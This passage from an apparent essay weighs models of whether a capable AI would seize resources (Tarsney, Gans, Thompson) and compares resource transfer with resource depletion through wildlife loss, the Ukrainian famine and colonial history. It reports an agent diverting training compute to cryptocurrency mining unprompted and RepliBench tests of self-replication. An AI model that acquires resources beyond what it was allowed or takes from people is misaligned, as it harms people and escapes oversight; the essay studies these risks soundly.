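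Tarsney admits that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that a resource helps with every possible goal. Real choices nearly always involve giving something up, and then there may be no fact about which option gives more power. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have a choice of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one half, leaving each of the others at one sixth. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better in the first position, where it is certain to avoid it, than in the second, where its chance of avoiding it is five in six. An agent that only wants to bring about one outcome does better in the second, where its chance is one half instead of one third. He proves that no complete ranking of positions by power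 could predict the choices of both kinds of agent.

The thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal would then give the agent reason to take the chance, unless it expected to do very well without that power or to lose a lot by trying. In a world with many powerful parties, where trying to seize power is dangerous and closes off other options, Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict rather little. An AI that could build its own chip factories would be closer to the first situation, while one that still had to buy chips from TSMC would be closer to the second.

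Tarsney also considers agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake, which would be exceptions to any rule meant to cover every goal. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so agents may still lean towards power on balance. He adds that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

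Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) are still more cautious in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They note that extra options can't make an agent's best available plan worse if the agent gives up nothing to get them and everything else stays the same, but they may not make it better either. In practice, acquiring resources takes time, changes the agent's surroundings and may provoke other people, so any estimate of its value has to include these effects. They conclude that resources are useful for some goals in some environments, and that a capable system need not have a general tendency to accumulate them.

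### Goals that can be satisfied

Giving an AI a modest goal, such as making exactly one million paperclips, might not stop it from acquiring resources without limit. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, recounts Bostrom's argument that an AI that reasons with probabilities can never be completely sure it has made a million. It might make extra paperclips to be safe or, if the number has to be exact, keep building better computers to check its count.

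Each check would be worth less than the one before. Suppose each recount cuts the chance of an undetected mistake by 90%. After nine recounts the chance is one in a billion, so a tenth would add less than one in a billion to the chance of success. An AI that cares only about success would still do the tenth recount if it gave up nothing by doing so. An AI that puts even a slight value on the electricity, or on the people who would otherwise use it, would stop.

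Goals with diminishing returns behave in much the same way. If an agent's utility is the square root of the resources it has, going from 1 unit to 2 adds about 0.41, while going from 100 to 101 adds only 0.05. A rich agent has less reason to take one more unit than a poor one, and a smaller drawback is enough to deter it. But the gain is still more than zero, so diminishing returns protect people only if effort, risk or some concern for the people affected gives the agent a reason not to take more.

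Designers could also tell an AI to accept any plan that is good enough, an idea that goes back to the economist Herbert Simon in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is safe by itself. Building a second AI that pursues the goal without restraint may count as a good enough plan, and the rule gives the first AI no reason to prefer a gentler one.

### Would an AI build something stronger than itself?

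Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, thinks an AI might have good reason not to build that second AI. He starts from a "jungle" economy, a model by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in which people don't trade and the strong take from the weak. Unlike the Bit Universe, this economy has owners.

In this economy, an AI takes everything if it is stronger than every person and the last available unit of resources would still add to its utility. The second condition often fails at first. A paperclip factory, for example, needs certain metals and machines and can't use most other things. But the AI can spend resources on research that lets it make paperclips from more kinds of material. Gans finds that it continues this research until spending one more unit on it makes only one more unit usable, or until everything is usable.

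An AI must also use resources to become strong enough to take from others. Suppose ten people, ranked from weakest to strongest, have ten units each. The AI can overcome the weakest without using any units, and each further person requires 3 units more than the last. It takes from the first four, who require 0, 3, 6 and 9 units, and stops at the fifth, who would require 12 but has only ten. If the requirement rose by only half a unit each time, even the strongest person would require just 4.5, and the AI would take everything. The AI starts with nothing, so it has to be able to overcome the first person without using any units. Gans mentions that philosophers imagine an AI getting started by persuading people and selling services.

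Gans then asks how the AI would become stronger. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, so to gain power it would have to create an AI whose goal is to accumulate power. That second AI would be stronger than its maker and would use everything it had, including resources it took from its maker, to become stronger still, leaving the first AI with no paperclips. The first AI would therefore face the same control problem with the second that people face with the first, and a clever AI would foresee this and not create the second. It could still create research AIs, which have no power to take things. Gans concludes that such an AI would get its resources only through voluntary trade, and that its existence could not make people worse off.

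Gans raises two objections to his own argument. The first is that a superintelligent AI might be better than people at giving its offspring the right goal, for example to gather resources and hand them over. He replies that the offspring could never be certain its work was finished, so it might keep resources back in case it needed more power later. The second is that an AI might improve itself directly and keep its original goals. It would then have no offspring to fear, and his earlier result, in which the AI takes everything, would apply again. Gans says his paper can't settle which is more likely.

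The second objection looks serious for AI as it now exists. A copy of an AI model begins with the same goals as the original, if the original has any, so an AI could set thousands of copies to work on acquiring compute without creating an AI with different goals. The argument also does not rule out people building an AI specifically to accumulate money or power. The argument may still apply when an AI has to train a new and more capable model and cannot be sure what goals that model will have.

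### What AI systems have done so far

These arguments all concern what an idealised agent would have reason to do. A trained system might not recognise such a reason, or might recognise it but not act on it, so the arguments need checking against how AI systems behave.

Thorstad's 2026 paper gathers some cases from simple systems, including two agents that sought keys and trees rather than compute or money. Researchers trained the first to open chests with keys, and it also picked up the goal of collecting keys. Thorstad reports that in a setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This apparent hoarding differs from what Omohundro described. His chess robot gathers resources because they help it win, whereas the key collector gathered keys at the expense of the task they were meant for. The second agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It chopped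 as fast as it could, and when researchers moved it to new surroundings, it deforested them.

Thorstad regards such mistakes as typical of very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and reduce suffering. This is some evidence that the model understands what people want, but much weaker evidence of what an agent would do with real laboratories and a budget.

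There is little public evidence of AI systems seeking compute or money without being told to. The most direct case comes from a technical report on ROME, an AI agent from a team linked to Alibaba. The team reported that the agent diverted some of the chips available during its training to mining cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks called for this. The agent used compute it already had to produce money, which fits the idea that money is useful to an AI that depends on people. But this is only one case, and it doesn't establish that the agent had any plan for the money.

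Tests of resource acquisition mostly measure ability. In RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, testers instructed AI agents to carry out the steps an AI would need to copy itself and keep running, including getting money and compute. The best models at the time could rent machines from cloud companies but had trouble with identity checks. Because the testers asked for this, the results don't show whether the models would do any of it on their own.

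## Who is harmed when a resource is used up rather than transferred?

If an AI did set out to acquire resources, who suffered would depend a good deal on what it took. For example, a thief might take a billion dollars from a pension fund with 400,000 members, or a developer might cover a billion dollars' worth of farmland with solar panels and servers and use the local water to cool them. Either could be a person, a company or an AI.

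### Two losses of a billion dollars

The fund's members lose an average of $2,500 each, and the fund can identify them all because it records what it owes each one. Some of the harm reaches other people, such as the owners of shops where the pensioners used to spend their money. But most of it falls on the members, and the thief gains roughly what they lose.

At $5,000 an acre, a billion dollars buys 200,000 acres of farmland, or about 800 square kilometres. One company might own all of it, but many other people eat what grows there. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) reports about 15.7 million square kilometres of cropland worldwide, or one square kilometre for roughly every 500 people. At that ratio, 800 square kilometres is the share of about 400,000 people, as many as the fund has members. If that land stopped producing food, they would not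 go hungry, because other farms could make up for such a small loss, though food might cost slightly more.

People near the site lose more. Tenants have to leave, farm workers lose their jobs, and neighbours may find less water in their wells. Lozano Carver (2026) reports in *Data center boom threatens Texas agriculture industry* that data centres and farms in Texas depend on much of the same water, land and electricity, and that this worries some people in farming. The birds and hares that live in the fields also lose their home.

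The billion-dollar price leaves out most of these losses. A buyer pays for what the land will earn its owner, so a neighbour's well or a skylark's nest adds nothing to the price. Down To Earth's *IPBES Nexus Report* gives an estimate of $10–25 trillion a year for the damage that fossil fuels, farming and fishing do to biodiversity, the climate, water and health. That is very roughly a tenth to a fifth of world economic output. The estimate is imprecise, and it includes pollution as well as land and water that people have used up.

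### Who can get something back

If someone steals money from a fund, a court can make the thief repay it, and a repaid dollar is as good as the stolen one. If the thief has spent the money, an insurer or the government can replace it. Nothing about money itself prevents full repayment, though the fund's members may still never get their money back.

Land typically can't return to farming after a company builds a large data centre on it, because construction changes the soil structure and drainage, according to *How Data Centers Are Changing Rural Agriculture* (Martin, 2026). Solar panels on posts are easier to remove, and sheep can sometimes graze between them. Groundwater that refills slowly may take centuries to recover, and extinction is permanent.

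A resource that can't be returned can often be compensated for, but compensation mainly helps owners. A court can order the developer to pay the market price, and the landowner can buy another farm. Other people first have to show they lost something the law recognises as theirs. A farm worker usually has no right to next year's job. Texas law generally lets landowners pump the groundwater under their land even if a neighbour's well runs dry, although local districts can limit pumping.

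People not yet born can't sue over a resource that has been used up, but they may inherit something in exchange for it. *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* (2023) argues that the global economy has invested heavily in people's skills and in assets such as buildings and machines, while running down nature. Someone born in 2080 might reasonably prefer a good hospital to another square kilometre of pasture. But if an AI covered the pasture with computers that only calculated digits of pi, that person would lose the pasture and inherit nothing useful in its place.

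Animals depend on laws that people enforce for them. The US Endangered Species Act bans harming endangered animals, and for decades regulators counted "significant habitat modification or degradation" as harm. The Supreme Court upheld this definition, according to *Trump Administration Kills Protections for Endangered Wildlife Habitat* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group. The Trump administration withdrew the definition in July 2026.

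Accounts of the new position differ. According to SEJ's *Trump Allows Habitat Destruction in Endangered Species Rollback* (2026), destroying a nest or habitat is now illegal only if it is intentional. According to Jones's *ESA Harm Rule Reshapes Wildlife Protection* (2026), changing a habitat now counts as harm only if the facts show that it directly injured or killed protected animals. On either account, a company that clears a wood without caring what lives there faces less legal risk under the Act than someone who shoots the animals. Federal agencies still have a separate duty not to destroy critical habitat.

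### What human land use has done to wildlife

The best-documented case of harm by indifference is what people have done to wild animals. For the most part, people cleared forests and grassland for food, not out of hostility to the animals that lived there.

Watson (2019) told the US Congress that changes in land use, mainly the conversion of native habitat into farmland, had been the largest cause of biodiversity loss on land for several decades. He had chaired IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, while it prepared its 2019 global assessment. According to IPBES, crops and livestock take up more than a third of the world's land surface and nearly 75% of its freshwater resources. *LIFE*, a 2025 paper on mapping extinction risk, quotes figures from the Red List of threatened species showing that farming threatens 70% of the vertebrate species that live on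 land and logging threatens 46%.

Researchers have also estimated how much of the wild animals' energy supply people take. Plants use sunlight to grow, and nearly all land animals live on that growth, either by eating plants or by eating other animals that do. Matej and colleagues use a computer model to estimate how much would grow each year if nobody used the land. They then work out how much is left for other living things after people have replaced wild plants with fields and buildings and taken the harvest. The difference is the growth that people appropriate:

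appropriated growth = potential growth − growth left in ecosystems

On today's cropland, for example, wild plants would add about 8,660 million tonnes of carbon a year. Crops add about 9,520 million tonnes with the help of fertiliser and irrigation, but harvesting removes or kills about 6,780 million, which leaves about 2,750 million. That is about 5,920 million tonnes less than wild plants would add, so people appropriate 68% of the potential growth.

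| Land use in 2020 | Area (million km²) | Potential growth (million tonnes of carbon a year) | Appropriated growth | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 15.7 | 8,664 | 5,918 | 68% |
| Grazing land | 47.1 | 23,060 | 3,439 | 15% |
| Forestry | 19.9 | 14,510 | 1,636 | 11% |
| Built-up land | 1.6 | 881 | 734 | 83% |
| All land, including wilderness | 131.6 | 62,348 | 11,727 | 19% |

Matej and colleagues assume a share for built-up land and apply it everywhere. The total varies by region, from 13% in Russia and Central Asia to 36% in Europe. People use land that accounts for about three-quarters of the world's potential growth, but they leave much of that growth to other species, especially on grazing land and in forests.

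No one can measure what would grow if people had never used the land, so estimates depend on the model. For the year 2000, estimates of the world's potential growth range from about 60 to 78 billion tonnes. Older estimates of the share that people take were higher. *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* (2010) gives about 40%, and *Economic factors underlying biodiversity loss* cites one of about 33%. The estimate also depends on what researchers count, and will be higher if they include everything that grows on farmland rather than only what people harvest.

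Wild animals have declined while people and their livestock have multiplied. In the 1850s, the world's wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Wild mammals now weigh about 60 million tonnes, while people and domesticated mammals weigh about 1.1 billion, the Weizmann Institute reports. Some of the decline was due to deliberate killing, since the figures include whales, which people hunted for oil and meat.

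WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) gives a better-known figure, an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022 in the animal populations that researchers monitor. This is an average of the proportional change in each population, not the share of wild animals that have disappeared. Ritchie's *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations* (2026) reports that half of the 35,803 populations were shrinking, 43% were growing and 7% were stable. The index uses a geometric mean, which a few steep falls can lower sharply. If one population fell by 95% and another grew by 20%, this method would give an average fall of about 76%.

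WWF also reports that species are going extinct at 100 or more times the natural rate, but that wildlife has recovered where people worked to bring it back. So the harm depended on how much people wanted the land and how much they cared about what lived there, and was not an inevitable result of people being more capable than other animals.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because people, unlike animals, can see a threat coming and go to court or fight back. But the example of wildlife shows that one species can do enormous harm to others without meaning to, mostly by using the land and plant growth those others need.

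### Harmless conversion and deadly transfers

Using things up is not always worse than taking them. Nearly all production converts matter. A baker turns flour into bread and a steelworks turns ore into girders, and usually nobody is worse off. Farmland replaced wild habitat, but billions of people would starve without it.

Who is harmed also depends on where a data centre is built. Companies are building many of the largest new US data centres on former farmland or desert, according to CBS News' *Data centers are changing America's landscape, report says*. Building in a desert doesn't take a field out of production, but it may still harm wildlife or use scarce water.

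Taking goods without changing them can also kill. In 1932 and 1933, Soviet officials requisitioned grain from farmers in Ukraine, and millions of people died in the famine that followed. The grain was still good food when it left the farms. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) finds that Ukraine had produced enough food in 1932 to avoid a famine.

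Markevich and colleagues compared regions across the Soviet Union and found that more people died where ethnic Ukrainians had made up a larger share of the population before the famine. The state also took more grain from those regions and left less behind. Deaths were unrelated to how productive a region's farms were, and restrictions on migration made the famine worse. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated that anti-Ukrainian bias in Soviet policy explained up to 92% of famine deaths in Ukraine, about half of that through planned grain requisitions.

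*Stalin's Famine*, an article on the Broadstreet blog, reports that deaths across provinces were either unrelated to the 1932 harvest or higher where it was larger. If a bad harvest alone had caused the famine, provinces that grew less grain should have had more deaths. The article adds that, within Ukraine, more people died in districts where the state had pushed more farms into collectives, even after allowing for climate and weather.

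Policy singled out Ukrainians, so Ukraine was not a case of indifference, but it still shows that a transfer can be as deadly as any conversion. Stealing money can also kill, if the victim needed it for medicine.

### When using something up hurts people

Whether using up a resource seriously harms people depends largely on whether the use leaves less for them, whether they need the resource to live, and whether they can get a substitute.

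A use is rival if it leaves less for others. Collecting sunlight on an empty rooftop is hardly rival, because it takes almost nothing from anyone, but when water evaporates from a cooling tower, a neighboring farm can no longer use it. Farmland, fresh water and electricity are shared inputs, meaning scarce resources that both people and an AI could use, so an AI's use of them is likely to be rival. Using compute can also be rival, though losing an hour of it usually harms a person less than losing a day's water.

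Market value is a poor guide to how much people need something. A billion dollars' worth of paintings could be destroyed without depriving anyone of a basic necessity. Water is usually cheap because it is plentiful. At a dollar per cubic metre, a billion dollars' worth would give 55 million people 50 litres a day for a year, enough for drinking, cooking and washing.

Even a necessity may be replaceable. If a data centre takes over a farm in a country with good roads and full shops, people can eat food from elsewhere. Some communities in Central Africa have fewer choices. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* (2026) estimates that people in the region ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, and warns that hunting and forest loss are reducing the supply. Some communities that depend on this meat have no tradition of keeping livestock and no access to farmed meat.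 A logging company could pay the forest's legal owner in full and still leave these people without enough to eat.

The taker can also make substitutes harder to reach. Soviet restrictions on migration kept hungry people away from places with more food. An AI could have the same effect unintentionally, for example by using water that a neighbouring region would otherwise have sent during a drought.

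Substitutes also run out as the taker uses more. If the world's farms could produce 10% more on their remaining land, they could make up for the loss of about 9% of cropland of average quality, or 1.4 million square kilometres. That is slightly less than all the built-up land in the world today. Each square kilometre lost beyond that would take away the food of about 550 people. People could free some land by eating less meat, but the poorest would probably go hungry long before the world as a whole ran short.

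## Does it protect people that they are productive?

Someone who lives by taking what other people produce has a reason to keep them alive and working. Oppenheimer's herdsmen spared their captives because they needed people to tend the animals. If an AI depended on human output, draining a region's water or paving over its farms would harm the AI as well as the people there. Someone who wants only the land doesn't have this reason to spare the people on it, and both cases are common in history.

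### Wanting people's work and wanting their land

In the United States before the Civil War, planters wanted the labour of enslaved people, while settlers wanted the land of Indigenous people. The law made the child of an enslaved woman a slave as well, so planters profited when the enslaved population grew, and they hunted down people who ran away. Settlers, who gained when Indigenous people left or died, drove them out. Enslaved and Indigenous people both suffered terribly, and the planters' interest in labour didn't stop them from whipping people or selling children away from their parents.

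This difference matters a great deal in the study of settler colonialism, in which newcomers come mainly to occupy land, not to profit from the labour of the people already there. In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, Wolfe (2006) writes that settlers break up native societies and build a new society on the land they have seized. Wolfe distinguishes this "logic of elimination" from genocide, although it has sometimes led to it. Settlers can also get rid of a society by moving its members elsewhere or absorbing them.

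Where Europeans in North America wanted furs, they needed Indigenous hunters and traders. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, an essay from the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes Jennifer Roback's observation that the English saw an advantage in friendly relations because the fur trade was profitable and war was costly.

Being productive did not protect people whose land others wanted. The Cherokee in Georgia were successful farmers, but their fields and the discovery of gold made the land more attractive to settlers. In 1835 American officials signed a removal treaty with a small group of Cherokee who had no authority to speak for the nation. The Army later marched thousands of Cherokee to what is now Oklahoma.

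For several decades, however, the United States acquired land mostly by treaty. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why violence later became so much more common. According to the International Center for Law and Economics' summary of their work, treaties were frequent and battles rare from the country's founding until about 1830, and warfare became the usual way to settle disputes as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change slightly later, reporting that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840 and that there were more battles than treaties over the next thirty years.

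Anderson and McChesney's explanation depends on who paid for the fighting. Settlers who had to fight for land themselves, or with a local militia, had good reason to negotiate. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that it would be cheaper, as well as more just, to use force against white intruders on Indian land than to fight an Indian war for their sake. A standing army let settlers and railway companies pass the cost on to taxpayers, and it created professional soldiers who could benefit from war. *Reason* dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while the Independent Institute dates it to the end of the Civil War in 1865.

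A count of treaties exaggerates how freely people traded, since it would include the treaty that removed the Cherokee. The federal government also failed to pay the Santee Sioux of Minnesota, who sold 24 million acres in 1851 for $1.41 million, or about six cents an acre, according to the Independent Institute. Still, if Anderson and McChesney are right, settlers negotiated while they had a lot to lose by fighting, and not because they needed the sellers to go on producing anything.

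In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky uses the same history to argue that trade may not protect people from a superintelligence. Europeans did not always gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, he writes, because "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on." He also compares people with horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived. Their work did not always pay for their hay, and many went to glue factories.

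### What conquerors gained from industrial countries

Most of a modern industrial country's wealth, unlike that of a valley of pasture, depends on skilled people going to work each day, and after a conquest they could work badly or not at all. Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, argues that conquering such countries was often worthwhile anyway. He studied Germany's occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr between the wars, the Japanese empire, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe during the Cold War. He concluded that a ruthless invader can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and forcing the defeated to collaborate.

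Occupied France's payments to Germany between 1940 and 1944 were among the largest recorded transfers from one country to another. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) uses a model of the French economy to estimate that the payments required ordinary people to cut their consumption by 16% for twenty years. Germany also drafted French workers, and wage and price controls added to the burden. Germany could collect all this only while French people kept working, so it had a reason not to empty the country of people, but their productivity also made France worth exploiting.

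*Vassals can be good for you*, a review in Times Higher Education, called Liberman's book clever but unconvincing. It noted that Japan's expansion into South-East Asia led to a clash with the much stronger United States, and that Soviet domination of Eastern Europe led to the creation of NATO and an expensive arms race. These costs came from powerful outsiders rather than from the conquered people's refusal to work, and people facing a single dominant AI would have no outsiders to help them.

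Conquerors also don't always act on their economic interests. Nazi Germany murdered millions of Jews, many of them skilled workers, while its war industries were short of labour. The Soviet Union had reason to want future harvests from Ukraine, but it took so much grain in 1932 and 1933 that millions starved. An AI indifferent to people would have no hatred to override its interests, but it could still misjudge how much it could take from them.

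*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models when the two sides in a conflict would resort to mass killing. It predicts that mass killing is most likely in countries with large incomes from natural resources and low labour productivity. In the model, polarisation and limits on how groups can share the resource income also raise the risk. Data on countries and on individual ethnic groups confirmed the role of oil, gas and diamonds. One plausible reason is that an oil well, unlike a workshop, keeps producing after the people living near it have died. Countries that rely on oil may also differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, so the pattern alone does not establish why the killings happened.

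### Robbers who stay

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1993 why a bandit might treat victims better after settling among them. A roving bandit takes everything from a village, because the next bandit would take whatever was left. A stationary bandit controls the village, keeps other bandits out and collects every year, which gives him an "encompassing interest" in what the villagers produce. He gains by leaving them seed and tools, and perhaps by repairing the road to the mill.

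Suppose a village would produce 100 sacks of grain if nobody took any, and produces one sack less for every percentage point of the harvest that a bandit takes. A bandit who takes 10% gets 9 of the 90 sacks. One who takes 90% also gets 9, because the villagers produce only 10. The bandit gets the most by taking 50%, which is 25 of the 50 sacks. The villagers survive on the other 25, a quarter of what they would have had if nobody took any.

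In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare. In his example, it needs zinc to make paperclips. Thompson first assumes that people are in a fairly strong position, then weakens that position step by step.

### Punishing the AI or leaving it

At first, people own the zinc, and their government is strong enough to punish theft. The government might fine the AI, limit its electricity and compute, or cut off its internet access. The AI does best if it steals the zinc and gets away with it, but it does better buying the zinc than stealing it and being punished. So it buys the zinc if people can credibly threaten to punish it for stealing.

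For example, suppose that people lose 50 if a theft goes unpunished, but only 20 if they recover the zinc and punish the AI. They would punish the AI, so it would buy the zinc. If they would lose 80 by punishing it, they would let the theft go, and the AI would steal. Thompson notes that people might sensibly tolerate some theft by AI, just as they tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

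People's productivity makes no difference in this part of the model. To be protected, they need to be able to punish the AI without losing too much themselves, which would be easier while the AI still relied on human power companies and chipmakers.

Thompson's calculation also assumes that people get their zinc back. If an AI has already poured concrete over a farm, people have lost 50, and they would lose another 20 by punishing it, for a total of 70. They have no reason to punish it for this loss alone, though they would if punishment prevented further damage or deterred other AIs. A threat to punish is therefore less credible when the AI uses up what it takes than when people could get it back.

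Next, Thompson supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but has equally strong rivals that control other territories. People can move to a rival's territory and take some of their capacity to produce zinc with them. They leave for good if the AI takes everything but stay if it takes only a moderate share, so a patient AI would hold back to keep its producers. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by taking less from them.

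The threat to leave protects people who can take with them what the AI needs. An engineer who knows how to run a chip factory could move to another territory and be just as useful there. Farmers can't take their land, and an AI that wanted it for solar panels would lose nothing if they left. People also need somewhere to go, and a rival AI that had no use for human workers would have no reason to give refugees land to live on. Thompson himself points out that the AIs might collude.

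### When taxing beats stealing

Thompson then considers a single AI with no rivals, which people can neither punish nor escape. It can steal everything at once, or take a smaller share each year and leave people enough to go on producing. He calls the second choice taxing, although people get nothing in return for it.

Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year if it steals everything, and *s* what it gets in each later year. Let *T* be what it gets every year if it taxes instead. Thompson assumes that *S* is greater than *T*, and that *T* is greater than *s* because people who have lost everything have less reason to produce more and may no longer have the means.

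The AI's discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures its patience. It is how much the AI values a unit of zinc next year compared with a unit now. An AI with a δ of 0.9, for instance, is indifferent between 90 tonnes today and 100 tonnes in a year.

If the AI taxes for ever, it gets *T* now, δ*T* next year, δ²*T* the year after, and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). If it steals, it gets *S* now and *s* in every later year, which adds up to *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good as stealing when

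*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right side is what the AI gives up this year by not taking everything. The left side is how much its yearly income would fall after a theft, discounted because the fall comes later.

If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so δ must be at least 0.67.

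| Patience (δ) | Value of taxing for ever | Value of stealing everything | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | Steals |
| 0.67 | 120 | 120 | Either |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | Taxes |

This does not require much patience. An AI with a δ of 0.67 would demand 50% interest to wait a year for payment, and few human investors are that impatient. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backup copies of itself.

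But an AI also has to consider whether it will still be in control next year. Suppose it values every year equally but has a 40% chance each year of losing its position to a rival or a newer model. It then has only a 60% chance of receiving next year's income, which has the same effect as a δ of 0.6, so it would steal. An AI that expected people to shut it down soon would have even less reason to wait.

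A patient AI might go further than leaving people enough to live on. Thompson suggests that it could commit itself to a fixed tax rate, as some rulers have done, because people produce more when they expect to keep part of the gains. It is hard to see what would hold such a powerful AI to the promise, apart from its interest in getting more zinc later.

Thompson also considers slavery. An AI that owned everything people produced would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased their output enough, and it would avoid cruelty that reduced output. He sees this as some protection against gratuitous cruelty. It probably is, but planters whipped enslaved people to make them work harder, so an interest in output can also motivate cruelty.

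### Land that yields as much without people

In the sanctions part of Thompson's model, zinc is something people already own, but in the later parts they keep producing it, and produce less if the AI takes too much. The assumption that *s* is low depends on this change, and makes sense for zinc from human miners and smelters. But an AI with its own mining machines could extract the ore whether or not anyone lived nearby.

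Now suppose the AI wants the sunlight that falls on a valley. It could take 40% of the land for solar panels and leave the rest to the farmers, or take all of it. The sun shines just as brightly after the farmers have gone, so the AI gets as much in later years as in the first, and *s* equals *S*. The left side of Thompson's condition is then zero however patient the AI is, while the right side is still 60, so the AI would take all the land.

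Thompson doesn't discuss this case, so the result is an inference from his condition. It also turns out that *s* does not have to be anywhere near as high as *S* for the protection to fail. With *S* at 100 and *T* at 40, the AI needs more patience as *s* rises:

| Yearly income after taking everything (*s*) | Patience needed for the AI to tax |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | No value below 1 is enough |

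Once *s* is as high as *T*, the AI gets more in the first year without productive people than it would by taxing them, and at least as much in every later year. Thompson rules this out by assuming that *T* is greater than *s*. The model therefore explains how an AI would treat people whose output it needs, but it can't establish that an AI would need their output.

Some AI safety researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the near future, since these would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because an impatient AI would steal from people when a patient one would tax them. But a patient AI could have more reason to take people's land, because clearing and building on it takes a lot of work at first and the benefits come later.

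Suppose converting the valley gives the AI a net loss of 50 in the first year and a yield of 60 in each later year, while taxing the farmers yields 40 every year. An AI with a δ of 0.7 would value taxing at 133 and conversion at 90, so it would leave the farmers in place and tax them. An AI with a δ of 0.9 would value taxing at 400 and conversion at 490, so it would clear the valley.

Chips are currently much more like Thompson's zinc than like sunlight. If an AI took so much from the staff of TSMC, ASML and their suppliers that those people stopped working, it would soon stop getting new chips, so *s* would be close to zero. As machines took over their jobs, *s* would rise. An AI might therefore treat people well for years out of self-interest and then have less and less reason to, without any change in its goals.

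The model also treats humanity as a single producer. A real AI could look after the engineers who maintain its factories and force herders off land it wanted. It might support the engineers' children as future workers, but it would have no such reason to support retired people. Productivity would protect the people whose work the AI needed, and perhaps others whose safety those workers made a condition of working.

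### Refusing to produce

In his last case, Thompson considers an AI that gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It has no future income from these people to protect, so if they have a large stock of zinc, it takes all of it. Thompson borrows an answer from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. People can avoid having a stock to steal if they produce only what they need themselves and sell anything more only to buyers who pay in advance.

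Suppose the AI would get 5 by stealing the little that people have, 30 by ignoring them and doing something else, and 50 from zinc that people would make after receiving payment. It has to wait for the zinc, so it values the deal at 50 multiplied by its discount factor, which Thompson calls β in this case. If β is 0.8, the deal is worth 40 and the AI pays in advance. If β is 0.5, the deal is worth 25, so the AI ignores people and they stay at subsistence level. The AI prefers the deal when β is above 30/50, or 0.6.

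People have a reason to keep their side of the bargain, because if they take the payment and make nothing, the AI will seize what little they have.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't require people to be strong or the AI to be kind, but it only applies to work people haven't done yet. They can refuse to smelt next year's zinc or repair next year's machines, but they can't withhold sunlight, ore in the ground or a finished data centre. An AI that wanted these wouldn't need to pay anyone to produce them.

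Thompson's third option, in which the AI ignores people, also assumes that the AI has no use for the land they live on. People who produce only enough to live on still need fields and water. If an AI could use those for something else, people who produced little for it would be easier to displace.

Liberman's conquerors suggest another weakness. They could force people to work, so they didn't have to choose between stealing finished goods and paying in advance. An AI strong enough to ignore human governments might also use threats to make people work. It would then have reason to keep them alive, but they would get much less than the full market price they get in Thompson's model.

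Withholding output also requires people to act together. If most of the world's chip engineers refused to work, an AI might still get enough chips by paying a few thousand of them very well. Strikes have long had this problem. A small group with rare skills would find it easier to hold out than the population at large, and could demand more.

### Could people still offer something to an AI that needs nothing from them?

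Thompson gives two reasons why even an AI that could manage without people might treat them well. The first is comparative advantage, meaning that people might produce some things at a lower opportunity cost than the AI. The AI might be better than people at making zinc, but its computing power might be more useful for designing spacecraft or tiny machines. It could then leave zinc production to people and tax them.

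The argument is sound if employing people uses nothing but their time. But people also need land, food and energy. Suppose a worker makes zinc worth 10 units a year to the AI, while the land and water that support the worker would be worth 15 units if the AI used them for power and cooling. The AI would lose 5 units a year by leaving the work to that person, even if its chips had far better uses than making zinc. Yudkowsky's horses were in this position when their hay cost more than their work brought in.

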